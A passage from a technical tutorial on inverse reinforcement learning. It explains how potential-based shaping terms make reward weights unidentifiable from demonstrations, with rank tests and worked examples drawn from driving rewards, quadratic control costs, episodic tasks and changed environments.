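5. Otherwise, solve Fd = DΦ for d and Φ together. Each nonzero solution is an ambiguous direction with its potential.
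6. Check whether any solution has the same potential in every state. That one is the harmless constant, and any further independent direction needs attention.

If n is large, a shorter route uses the fact that shaping terms give every action zero advantage. Pick any convenient policy, treat each feature as if it were the reward, and compute the advantage of every action. A change of weights leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when the same combination of these advantages is zero everywhere. This takes k policy evaluations and the rank of a matrix with k columns instead of n + k. In the two rooms, under the policy of always staying, the advantages of switching are:

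| Feature | In room A | In room B |
|---|---|---|
| In B | 9 | −9 |
| Switches | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Ends in B | 10 | −10 |

The constant's advantage is zero everywhere, and −1 times the first row plus 0.9 times the last is zero. These are the same two directions as before.

EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, a software documentation page, describes a similar check that does not detect shaping terms. The check subtracts the features of a reference action from those of every other action and computes the rank of the differences. If the rank is full, known reward differences between actions determine unique weights. The page assumes that earlier steps have already recovered those reward differences, but shaping prevents this. For example, if the only feature is column B of D, its values for switching and staying differ by 0.9 in one room and −0.9 in the other, so it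 passes the check although its weight has no effect on behaviour. The feature "in B" fails because it does not depend on the action. But when it is the only feature, its span contains no shaping term, and a soft-optimal agent's behaviour reveals its weight. The page acknowledges that such state-only features can still affect choices through future states.

### When the dynamics are only estimates

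The test needs the true dynamics and discount factor. If the dynamics are unknown, long demonstrations can supply them, because a soft-optimal agent keeps trying every action. Cao and colleagues point out that simple frequency counts converge to the true transition probabilities if the agent can reach any state from any other.

But ranks are unreliable when the dynamics are estimated. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) warn of this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which develops rank tests for demonstrators in two environments. A tiny error in P can make an exact overlap only approximate. The computed rank then rises by one, and the test wrongly indicates that the demonstrations determine a weight.

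Their remedy is to require a margin. The smallest singular value of a matrix measures how close its columns are to being linearly dependent, and is zero if they are. Suppose the estimated transition matrix for each action is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest singular value of the difference. For a single environment and features that do not depend on the next state, their argument shows that the columns of the true [F D] are independent if the smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds γε√m. If the features include a constant, the second smallest singular value must exceed this threshold instead. According to Rolland and colleagues, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

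They also ran a feature-based rank test on an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states and two environments that differ in how much productivity fluctuates. For an unrestricted reward, the matrix had rank 552, below the required 799, so even two demonstrators could not determine the reward up to a constant. With a reward built from three features (sales, existing capital and investment), the matrix had the required rank of 803, and they recovered all three weights.

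A wrong discount factor can cause a different error. If the agent in the two rooms discounts by 0.9 and the practitioner enters 0.95, the test still finds two ambiguous directions but gives the second as (−1, +0.95). Moving the weights along that direction changes the agent's behaviour, and the test misses the true direction. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

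## Common feature designs that contain shaping terms

The rank test applies to one feature set in one environment. For several widely used designs, a few lines of algebra show, without running the test, that the feature span contains shaping terms and which weight changes produce them.

### One weight for every state-action pair

The most flexible linear reward has a separate feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 on all others. The weights are then the rewards r(s, a). The features span every possible reward, including every shaping term, so with n states there are n independent directions in which demonstrations cannot determine the weights.

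Each state x has its own direction, given by the potential that is 1 in x and 0 elsewhere. Moving one unit along it subtracts 1 from the weight of every action in x and adds γP(x | s, a) to the weight of every pair (s, a), where P(x | s, a) is the probability that taking a in s leads to x.

Cao and colleagues tried to recover such a reward in a randomly generated environment with ten states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They supplied the exact policy and dynamics and ran the fit from six random starting points. The training error fell almost to zero, and the fitted policy differed from the true one by amounts on the order of 0.0001. The fitted rewards were still wrong because ten of the 50 weights were free.

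Using a separate feature for each transition (s, a, s') leaves even more of the weights undetermined. The same environment would have 500 weights. They can vary in 450 directions that move reward between next states without changing its average, and shaping adds ten more, for a total of 460. The policy determines only the remaining 40 numbers. Skalse and Abate's count comes to 459 here because they also require every policy to keep the same expected total reward, which forces the potential to average zero over the starting states.

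### The same features at both ends of a move

Suppose an engineer measures a list of quantities ψ₁, ψ₂, … before and after each move, and uses both sets of measurements as features:

r(s, a, s') = u·ψ(s) + v·ψ(s')

Changing the weight on ψᵢ(s) by −1 and the weight on ψᵢ(s') by γ adds γψᵢ(s') − ψᵢ(s) to the reward. This is a shaping term with potential ψᵢ, so each measured quantity adds a direction in weight space that demonstrations cannot determine.

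Behaviour therefore determines only the combination γuᵢ + vᵢ for each quantity. A learner can move all the weight to the departure state, where it becomes uᵢ + vᵢ/γ, or to the arrival state, where it becomes γuᵢ + vᵢ. The features "in B" and "ends in B" in the two-room example were such a pair.

The pair can be harder to spot. In the investment model that Rolland and colleagues tested, a firm has capital k and invests an amount ak. A fraction δ of the old capital wears out, so next period's capital is k' = (1−δ)k + ak. Besides sales, the features are the remaining capital (1−δ)k and the investment ak. The first of these is a multiple of current capital, and the two add up to next period's capital. The potential Φ = k therefore gives a weighted sum of them:

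γk' − k = [γ − 1/(1−δ)] · (1−δ)k + γ · ak

In the firm's true reward, a unit of investment costs 1 and a unit of remaining capital is worth 1. If γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a firm that invests for free and values each unit of remaining capital at 0.77 would behave identically. Observing a second firm does not help tell these rewards apart, because both environments in the test share the equation for capital.

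Rolland and colleagues nevertheless found full rank, probably because they solved the model on a grid with 20 levels of capital. The value of k' from the equation usually falls between two levels, and moving it onto the grid breaks the identity slightly. They also worked from exact policies, so a faint signal was enough to recover the weights. With choice data from real firms, the estimates of these two weights would depend on an artefact of the grid.

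Designers also add shaping terms of this form on purpose. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) learned a linear function w·f(s) from demonstrations and used it as the potential to speed up another agent's training. In a maze, the shaped agent did worse than an unshaped one in the first episode, but its total reward over training was much higher (−93,592 against −151,526). In the last episode they scored −166 and −223, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.052). An observer who sees only fully trained agents, and uses f(s) and f(s') as features, could not tell which had received the extra reward.

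### Progress towards a goal

Rewards for driving usually include some measure of progress, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no standard definition of it. Many designers reward distance travelled or current speed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) warn that an agent can exploit rewards for progress by going round in circles, as the bicycle agent did.

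Rewarding the reduction in distance to the goal prevents this, but the reduction is nearly a shaping term. Let dist(s) be the distance left in state s. The potential Φ = −dist has the shaping term dist(s) − γdist(s'), and so

dist(s) − dist(s') = [dist(s) − γdist(s')] − (1−γ)dist(s')

A reward of 1 per metre of progress leads to the same behaviour as a penalty at every step of 1−γ per metre still to go. With γ = 0.99, this penalty is only 0.01 per metre. Demonstrations can reveal the weight on progress only through the effect of this small penalty.

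How small the effect is depends on how long a difference in distance lasts. Suppose one choice leaves the car a metre behind where it would otherwise be, and the gap lasts n steps. The total cost is

(1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ

| Steps the gap lasts | Cost if γ = 0.9 | Cost if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For example, a car that moves one metre per step might pause for one step when it is ten metres from its goal. It then stays a metre behind an undelayed car until that car arrives, ten steps later. Both cars make the same total progress, and the delayed car's discounted return is lower only because its progress comes later. The information in a demonstration grows with the square of such differences in value. With γ = 0.99, the choice to pause near the goal carries less than a hundredth of the information about the weight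 that it would carry if the pause lowered the return by the full 1. The weight is much easier to estimate on a trip of several hundred steps.

Adding the distance itself as a feature makes the ambiguity exact. If the features are progress and dist(s'), increasing their weights by 1 and 1−γ adds the shaping term for the potential −dist. When γ is 0.99, a driver with weights of 1 on progress and 0 on dist(s') therefore behaves exactly like one with weights of 0 and −0.01, or −1 and −0.02. The last driver heads for the goal just as the first does, even though its weight on progress is negative. If the second feature is dist(s) instead, the increases are γ and 1−γ. Without discounting, progress is a shaping term on its own.

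### Quadratic costs with linear dynamics

Control engineers often penalise squared error and squared effort. Cao and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional problem of this type, with a real-valued state s and action a. The next state is a linear function of both plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is a weighted sum of s², sa, a², s, a and 1. A soft-optimal agent then draws its action from a normal distribution with a mean linear in s and a constant variance. Three numbers describe this policy (the slope and intercept of the mean, and the variance), but the reward has six weights. The policy therefore leaves three degrees of freedom in the weights undetermined, which correspond to the three coefficients of a quadratic potential.

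The simplest case is s' = s + a. With γ = 0.9, the potential s² gives

0.9(s + a)² − s² = −0.1s² + 1.8sa + 0.9a²

and the potential s gives 0.9(s + a) − s = −0.1s + 0.9a. Together with the constant, these are the ambiguous directions:

| Potential | s² | sa | a² | s | a | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

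The potentials s² and s have no upper bound, so the telescoping argument works only if the expected value of γᵗΦ(s_t) shrinks to zero as t grows. This happens when the agent keeps the state near a target.

Most quadratic costs leave out the cross term sa. This removes the first direction, since no other potential can cancel the 1.8sa, but the second direction remains as long as both s and a are features. Suppose the true reward is −s² − a², which has its target at 0 and penalizes pushes in either direction equally. Subtracting 20 times the second direction adds 2s − 18a, which turns the reward into −(s − 1)² − a² − 18a, up to a constant. This reward has its target at 1 and subtracts an extra 18 for each unit of push to the right, yet it leads to exactly the same behavior. An engineer who needs to estimate the target should therefore include s and leave out a, if it is safe to assume that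 effort is penalized equally in both directions.

Leaving out the cross term works only if the dynamics create one. For the more general dynamics

s' = μ̄ + μₛs + μₐa + (σ̄ + σₛs + σₐa)Z

where Z is standard Gaussian noise, the potential s² produces the cross term 2γ(μₛμₐ + σₛσₐ)sa. If the agent simply sets the next state, s' = a, this is zero. The shaping term is then γa² − s², which lies in the span of the two squares. It is another case of measuring the same quantity at both ends of a move. The potential s produces the linear terms (γμₛ − 1)s + γμₐa. Cao and colleagues print the first coefficient as γμₛ + 1 in their theorem, but their own proof gives the minus sign.

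With more than one state variable, cross terms between states matter too. Suppose a vehicle has position p and speed v. Its next position is p + v, and the action changes only its speed. The potential p² then gives

0.9(p + v)² − p² = −0.1p² + 1.8pv + 0.9v²

The action does not appear in the shaping term, so a cost with the features p², pv and v² contains this term even if it treats effort separately. Dropping pv removes the shaping term.

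*Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation* (2024) proves a related result for optimal continuous-time controllers. Different pairs of state and control weight matrices can produce the same feedback rule. When the noise is independent of state and control, and the control weights stay the same, the theorem's equations reduce to adding a quadratic potential whose rate of change the control cannot directly affect. The potential p² is its discrete-time counterpart. The theorem also allows changes other than shaping, as one would expect when the expert makes no mistakes.

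Some quadratic features pass the check. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) includes two among its driving features: the squared difference between actual and desired speed, and squared jerk, where jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. Squared jerk includes the product of the previous acceleration and the new one. If the state consists of speed and previous acceleration, no shaping term can contain this product, because the previous acceleration appears only in Φ(s) and the new one only in Φ(s'). A shaping term that contained the squared speed difference would also contain a product of speed and acceleration, which neither feature includes. So a reward that uses only these two features has no ambiguous direction.

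### Linear MDPs

Theorists who study very large state spaces often assume a linear MDP, a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are linear in the features:

P(s' | s, a) = φ(s, a)·ν(s')

Here ν(s') is a vector of k numbers for each next state. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) studies inverse reinforcement learning in this setting, with rewards that are weighted sums of the same features.

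For any potential, the average over next states is

E[ Φ(s') | s, a ] = φ(s, a)·b, where b is the sum of ν(s')Φ(s') over all s'

This average lies in the feature span for any potential. The expected shaping term γφ(s, a)·b − Φ(s) therefore lies in the span exactly when Φ does, which means that some vector c satisfies φ(s, a)·c = Φ(s) for every state and action. The ambiguous direction is then γb − c.

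Constant potentials always meet this condition because the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of all the vectors ν(s') is a weight vector that gives a constant reward. An engineer can look for further directions by checking which combinations of features vary with the state but not with the action. If the features are linearly independent, each independent such combination adds one ambiguous direction.

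In the two rooms, the features "ends in A" and "ends in B" are the transition probabilities, so they form a linear MDP. Their only combinations that don't depend on the action are constants, so the only ambiguity is a harmless constant. Adding "in B", which depends only on the state, puts the potential of 1 in room B in the span and brings back the direction (−1, +0.9) on "in B" and "ends in B". In the extreme case, one indicator per state-action pair makes any dynamics linear in the features but also puts every potential in the span.

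### What the designs share

All the exact ambiguities above arise because the feature span contains both a quantity's current value and its expected value in the next state. The quantity can be a single feature, such as distance, or a combination, such as the firm's capital. In a linear MDP, the span always contains the expected next value, so the only question is whether it also contains the current value. With quadratic costs, the cross term is the last feature needed to express the expected next value of s².

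As a quick check before the rank test, a designer can compute the expected value one step later of each state quantity in the span and see whether it is also in the span. This check can miss a shaping term that enters as a single feature γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with neither part available separately.

### Checking published driving rewards

CARLA is an open simulator for research on self-driving cars. *CARLA* (2017) trains one of its driving agents by reinforcement learning with a reward made of five changes, each measured over a single time step:

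| Quantity | Reward for the change |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | +1 per metre closer |
| Speed | +0.05 per km/h gained |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 per unit added |
| Share of the car on the sidewalk | −2 × increase |
| Share of the car in the opposite lane | −2 × increase |

Suppose a researcher used these five changes as features and tried to learn the weights from demonstrations. According to Knox and colleagues, *CARLA*'s first author thought the discount factor was probably 0.99, and other users of the simulator report time steps of 0.1 seconds.

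Distance and speed fail the check for a car that stays on its route. If acceleration is constant within each step, the car covers 0.05(v + v') metres, where v and v' are its speeds in metres per second at the start and end of the step. The progress feature is therefore a multiple of v + v', and the speed feature is a multiple of v' − v. Linear combinations of the two can produce any weighting of v and v', including the shaping term 0.99v' − v. In the units of the table, a reward of 1 per metre of progress is interchangeable with 2.76 per km/h gained. The published weights of 1 for progress and 0.05 for speed would give the same driving as weights of 0 and 2.81, which give the car no reward for approaching its goal.

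The two weights can be distinguished only when speed and progress diverge, for instance when the car takes a wrong turn. Skilled drivers rarely take wrong turns, so their demonstrations would contain little information about how to divide the reward between the two features.

The other three features are close to shaping terms in the same way as progress, and the formula 1 − γⁿ shows how much their weights affect behaviour. A car that drives fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 and regains 2 when it leaves. If it stays for one second, the discounted loss is 2(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.19. The weight on collision damage is easier to learn because damage is cumulative, so the loss is never reversed and a collision lowers the return by its full weight.

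Knox and colleagues evaluate driving rewards without discounting, which they consider correct for tasks that end. All five CARLA features are then exact shaping terms, so a detour along the sidewalk does not lower the total reward if the car causes no damage and still finishes in the same state.

Newer rewards have similar features. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines progress along the lane centre with current speed. For a car that follows the lane, these two features also span v and v', so they contain the same shaping term.

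Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned weights from demonstrations, using recordings of drivers on a California highway. Their features include speed, the absolute values of acceleration and jerk, and measures of risk from nearby cars. Taking absolute values keeps braking from cancelling speeding up, so the acceleration features do not telescope as signed acceleration would. Speed does telescope, because they sum each feature over five seconds without discounting, and the sum of the speeds is proportional to the distance covered, which is the final position minus the starting position. All the trajectories they compare for a given scene start from the same state, so the weight on speed affects the comparison only through where each trajectory ends.

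## How the end of an episode changes the ambiguity

The exact ambiguities described so far arise in processes that never end. Most tasks that people demonstrate do end, for example when the driver arrives, someone wins the game or time runs out. An ending can resolve some ambiguities in the weights and create others.

### What remains after the last step

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

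γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence s₀, but it can often influence the final state s_T and the length T. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping therefore changes the best policy. An agent can enter one of two final states, g₁ for a reward of 0 or g₂ for a reward of 100. The potential is 1000 at g₁, 10 at g₂ and 0 in the state before them. If γ is 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for entering g₁ and 109 for entering g₂, so the agent now prefers g₁. The same happens for any γ above 10/99.

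*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the final potential stays in the total because no later move subtracts it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the total instead.

A shaping term therefore leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged only if the agent's choices do not affect the expected value of γᵀΦ(s_T). Setting Φ = 0 at every terminal state is the usual way to guarantee this, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Grześ extends the rule to time limits, requiring zero potential wherever an episode stops but letting the same state keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it. Any constant c shared by all final states also works without discounting, but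 with discounting it contributes cγᵀ, which depends on how soon the agent finishes.

Designers do not always follow this rule. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that learning algorithms have to cut episodes off at some length, and that the last state then depends on the policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero final potentials on purpose, because with zero final potentials all episodes that miss the goal would have the same return. The method gives up the guarantee of an unchanged policy to learn faster. An observer could learn something about the potential from an agent trained this way.

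In inverse reinforcement learning, the features determine the potential at the end of an episode. The distance to the goal is zero on arrival, so the trade-off between progress and distance remains ambiguous for trips that end at the goal. If the driver knows that some trips will end elsewhere, for instance at a time limit, the leftover potential term penalises stopping far from the goal, and the demonstrations can separate the weights on progress and distance.

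The rank test for never-ending processes also works for episodes that end if we model each terminal state as one that the agent never leaves, with one action and every feature equal to zero. In that row, the equation Fd = DΦ becomes 0 = (γ − 1)Φ, so the terminal state's potential must be zero.

### A step cost or a finishing bonus

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, and γ is 0.9. One possible reward charges 0.1 for every step. Another pays 0.9 for the final step and nothing before it. An agent that takes T steps collects

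−0.1(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵀ⁻¹) = 0.9ᵀ − 1

under the step cost, and 0.9ᵀ⁻¹ · 0.9 = 0.9ᵀ under the bonus.

| Steps to the goal | Total under the step cost | Total under the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| 20 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| Never arrives | −1 | 0 |

Suppose a linear reward has one feature that equals 1 on every step and another that equals 1 only on the final step. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising their weights by 0.1 and 0.9 respectively adds the shaping term for a potential of −1 before the end and 0 at the end. This raises the discounted total by exactly 1 for every finishing time, so the original and modified rewards lead to the same behaviour, even if chance affects when the agent arrives.

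The demonstrations determine only the final-step weight minus nine times the every-step weight. That difference is 0.9 for both rewards above, and also for weights of 0.1 on every step and 1.8 on the final one. An agent with this last pair of weights is rewarded for every step, yet it heads for the goal exactly as an agent penalized for every step does.

A second way for the episode to end can separate the weights. Suppose a crash also ends the episode, but only reaching the goal earns the bonus. Under the step penalty, a quick crash is as good as a quick arrival, whereas under the bonus it earns nothing. But if the engineer adds a feature that marks crashes, raising the step weight by 0.1 and the goal and crash weights by 0.9 each again adds only a shaping term.

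Without discounting, the potential of −1 before the end produces a shaping term of 1 on the final step and 0 on all others. If every episode ends, the finishing bonus adds the same amount to every episode's total reward, so its weight has no effect on behaviour. The step cost does affect behaviour because its total grows with the number of steps.

### When a constant feature matters

In a process that never ends, a constant feature adds a direction in which the weights are ambiguous, but this is harmless because the feature adds the same amount to every policy's return. When the agent can influence the episode's length T, a constant reward of c per step adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, an amount that depends on T. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that constant shifts are harmless only if episodes have a fixed or otherwise controlled length.

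Suppose the step feature is the only feature in the goal task. With a weight of −0.1, the agent hurries to the goal. Adding 0.1 to the reward for each step makes every finishing time equally good, and adding 0.2 makes the agent avoid the goal for as long as possible. Demonstrations can therefore reveal the weight on a constant feature if no finishing feature can offset it. A reward learned "up to a constant" from fixed-length episodes still needs the right constant before it can be used in a task where the agent can finish early.

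### A deadline that the demonstrator knows

Now suppose that every episode lasts exactly T steps, the demonstrator knows this, and nothing after the last step matters. The reward r(s, a) is the same function at every step, but the soft-optimal policy changes with the time left, so we write it as π_t. At the last step there is no future to consider, and any two actions a and b satisfy

log π_{T−1}(a | s) − log π_{T−1}(b | s) = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

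At the last decision of an episode, no future rewards remain, so the agent's choice reveals differences in immediate reward alone. It does not reveal u(s), a number added to the reward of every action in state s. One step earlier, the agent's action affects the next state, so its choice reveals something about u unless the average of u over next states is the same for every action. Each earlier decision adds a similar condition. The function u remains undetermined only if the agent's choices do not affect the expected discounted sum of u, however many steps remain.

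In terms of shaping, the potential can now depend on the time. A change δ(s, a) in the reward is invisible exactly when some potentials Φ₀, …, Φ_T satisfy

δ(s, a) = γE[ Φ_{t+1}(s') | s, a ] − Φ_t(s) for every t from 0 to T − 1, with Φ_T = 0

at every state that the agent can reach at time t. Because the reward does not change over time, the same δ has to satisfy all T equations, and few changes can.

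The two rooms A and B, with γ = 0.9, show where the extra information comes from. In a never-ending process, the following weights on "in B" and "ends in B" all led to the same behaviour. With a known deadline, the agent's probability of ending a step in room B is:

| Weight on "in B" | Weight on "ends in B" | Before the last step | On the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
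| −4 | 4.5 | 0.711 | 0.989 |

An agent rewarded only for starting a step in B has no reason to go there on its last move, while an agent rewarded for arriving in B still does. The two agents make the same decisions at every earlier step, so a 100-step demonstration contains only one decision that is informative about this direction. A researcher therefore needs more episodes, not longer ones, to estimate it well. In other environments, the end of the episode can affect several decisions, but its influence on a decision k steps earlier shrinks at least as fast as γᵏ.

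The demonstrator must be planning for that deadline. If a camera stops recording after five seconds but the driver keeps driving, the last recorded decision is no more informative than the others.

The learner also has to know the demonstrator's reward for the final state. If that reward is unknown, one can add any shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at every step and cancel the leftover term by subtracting Φ(s_T) from the final reward. The reward is then as ambiguous as it is in a never-ending process. The finishing bonus in the goal task was an unknown final reward of this kind.

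### How varied the possible paths must be

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when demonstrations with a fixed horizon determine the whole reward up to a constant. They start with the total reward of each path. If the dynamics are deterministic and there is one starting state, a soft-optimal agent follows each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the path probabilities determine all the totals up to a shared constant.

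This can fail if the dynamics are random. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state, and the reward in one state is 10 higher than in the others. The agent cannot influence how often it visits that state, so it picks actions uniformly, just as it would if all states had the same reward.

The remaining step is to recover the reward of each state-action pair from the path totals. Without discounting, a path's total is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the path visits the pair. If the visit counts vary enough across paths, these equations have only one solution.

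Kim and colleagues prove when a horizon is long enough to determine the reward up to a constant, for environments in which the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. Suppose the path totals are already determined and the agent can reach any pair from some starting pair in exactly T₀ steps. Then any horizon of at least 2T₀ is long enough. If no such T₀ exists, no horizon determines the reward up to a constant.

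The condition holds exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. It fails on a chessboard-like grid where each move changes the colour of the agent's square, because every cycle has even length. Adding a single action that leaves the agent in place makes the condition hold. For this reason, Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists to let a mouse stay still in a maze if they want to infer what it values.

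Cao and colleagues extend this to random dynamics and to any known final reward. They consider the demonstrator's possible plans, each a fixed sequence of actions. For every plan, they calculate the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Their Theorem 4 has two conditions:

- Every state can be the agent's current state at the last decision.
- Among the vectors of expected visits, there are as many linearly independent ones as there are states.

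If both conditions hold, the time-dependent policy determines the reward up to a constant. If every state is possible at the last decision but the visit vectors are not varied enough, the reward remains ambiguous. The proof starts from the last decision, which leaves one unknown number per state. For every plan, the visit counts multiplied by these unknowns, plus a quantity calculated from the observed policy, must equal the value of the starting state. Each independent plan therefore gives another equation.

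Cao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three states. From A, the agent can go to B or C, while B always leads to A and C always leads to B. With γ = 1 and a horizon of 7, the visit counts are varied enough. The paths are short enough to check smaller horizons by hand. With a horizon of 4, the agent can follow only three sequences of states:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
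|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every path visits A twice, so an extra reward for being in A does not change which path is best. A fifth step removes this ambiguity, because the path A, B, A, B, A visits A three times and the other paths visit it twice.

For deterministic dynamics, they also give bounds on the horizon. If the agent can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 steps are enough. If it cannot stay but can return in either R or R' moves, where R and R' share no factor above 1, d + RR' steps are enough. The same bounds hold for random dynamics if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states.

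### A test for features and a fixed horizon

The number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon, so checking their visit vectors one at a time soon becomes impractical. With four actions and a horizon of 15, there are more than 268 million plans. Shehab and colleagues instead solve for the reward change and the time-dependent potentials together, using the T equations above and including only the states that the agent can reach at each time. For 25 states, four actions and 15 steps, this gives at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns. Their method's computing time grows polynomially with the horizon.

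The reward changes that solve these equations form a linear space, which always contains the constants because every episode has the same length. If this space has dimension 1, the policy determines an unrestricted reward up to a constant.

The same matrix can show that the model is wrong. In a never-ending process, any policy that gives every action positive probability can be explained by some reward. With a fixed horizon, a single unchanging reward has to explain the policy at every time step, and no such reward exists for most time-varying policies. In the example with 25 states, the policy has up to 1,125 independent probabilities, but the reward has only 100 entries.

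Shehab and colleagues also give a test for whether behaviour determines path totals under random dynamics, a question that Kim and colleagues had left open. The test can be slow because the number of possible paths may grow exponentially. Their algorithm checks one path at a time, so it doesn't need to store them all in a large matrix.

For linear rewards, Theorem 17 in the paper restricts a reward's equivalence class (all the rewards that lead to the same policy) to the rewards in the feature span. A direction d is therefore ambiguous only if d·φ(s, a) is one of the reward changes that solve the T equations. If the features cannot produce a constant reward, the policy may determine the reward exactly.

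They tried the test on three 5-by-5 grids with a horizon of 15 and a single starting cell. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is.

| Grid | Reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|
| No obstacles | Only constants, from any starting cell |
| A strip of cells that the agent can leave but not re-enter, starting inside | Also changes to rewards in the strip |
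| A wall that forces the agent up the left column, starting at the bottom | Also changes to rewards in that column |

In the grid without obstacles, the policy no longer determined the reward when Shehab and colleagues removed self-transitions, the steps in which the agent stays in place. In the grid with the wall, the agent has to climb the left column, so the reward for those cells can't be inferred from its behaviour.

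Features can remove this last ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, in the grid with the wall. The reward had two features, one for each landmark, equal to minus the number of horizontal and vertical moves needed to reach it. For all four placements of the landmarks they tried, the policy determined the reward at least up to a constant, because no weighting of the two distances could reproduce a hidden change in the left column.

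For three of the placements, the overlap with the invisible changes was zero, so behaviour determined both weights. For the fourth, the overlap consisted of the constants. On this grid, that is possible only if the landmarks are in opposite corners, where the two distances always add up to 8. Raising both weights by the same amount then lowers every reward by the same constant, so behaviour determines only the difference between the weights. An agent that likes being near the burger joint behaves like one that dislikes being near the charging station. Moving one landmark out of its corner would let a researcher find out how much the agent values each.

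### Rewards that change over time

A known deadline reduces the ambiguity this much only because the reward function is the same at every step. If the reward function can vary by step, shaping with any potentials Φ₀ to Φ_{T−1} changes it in a way that demonstrations can't reveal, as long as the potential after the last step is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence result for fixed-length tasks allows such rewards, so it retains all of the shaping ambiguity.

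Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes of fixed length in which the reward can change at each step. With n states, m actions and T steps, the reward has Tnm entries, of which Tn remain free even when the policy is known. They narrow the choice by looking for a reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extends each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, and then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Several rewards may still fit within an interval, and the algorithm picks one of them.

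## Shaping that survives a change of environment and shaping that does not

Moving the weights along an ambiguous direction does not harm planning in the environment of the demonstrations. But people often learn a reward to use it elsewhere, for example to train another car in another city. An ambiguous direction remains harmless after such a change if the features reproduce a shaping term on every move, but it can make the agent do the wrong thing if they reproduce the term only on average under the training dynamics. We again assume that the process never ends, that γ is below 1 and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

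### Two rooms with the buttons swapped

Suppose the agent in the two rooms acts by pressing one of two buttons, "stay" and "switch". Its true reward is 1 for each step that starts in B, and γ is 0.9. A learner with the features "in B" and "ends in B" can't tell the true weights (1, 0) from (0, 0.9), and returns the second pair. Now suppose the buttons swap effects, so that "stay" changes rooms and "switch" leaves the agent where it is.

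The effect depends on how the program computes "ends in B". If it checks which room the agent actually ends in, a step that ends in B still receives 0.9. From A, the agent presses "stay" to reach B and then "switch" to remain there, which is also the best plan under the true reward.

But the program may have stored the feature as a table over state-action pairs, as the rank test does. The table has a 1 for "switch" in A and for "stay" in B, because those actions used to lead to B. After the rewiring, pressing "switch" in A still earns a learned reward of 0.9, although the agent stays in A. The agent therefore presses "switch" forever, earning 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 in learned reward and no true reward. If it starts in B, it presses "stay", moves to A and remains there.

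The last two columns below give the advantage of going to B over staying in A for an agent that starts in A after the rewiring. A negative number means the agent prefers the wrong room.

| Weight on "in B" | Weight on "ends in B" | Φ(B) of the added shaping term | Feature checks the actual next room | Feature uses the old table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
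| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| −4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.9 | −8.1 |

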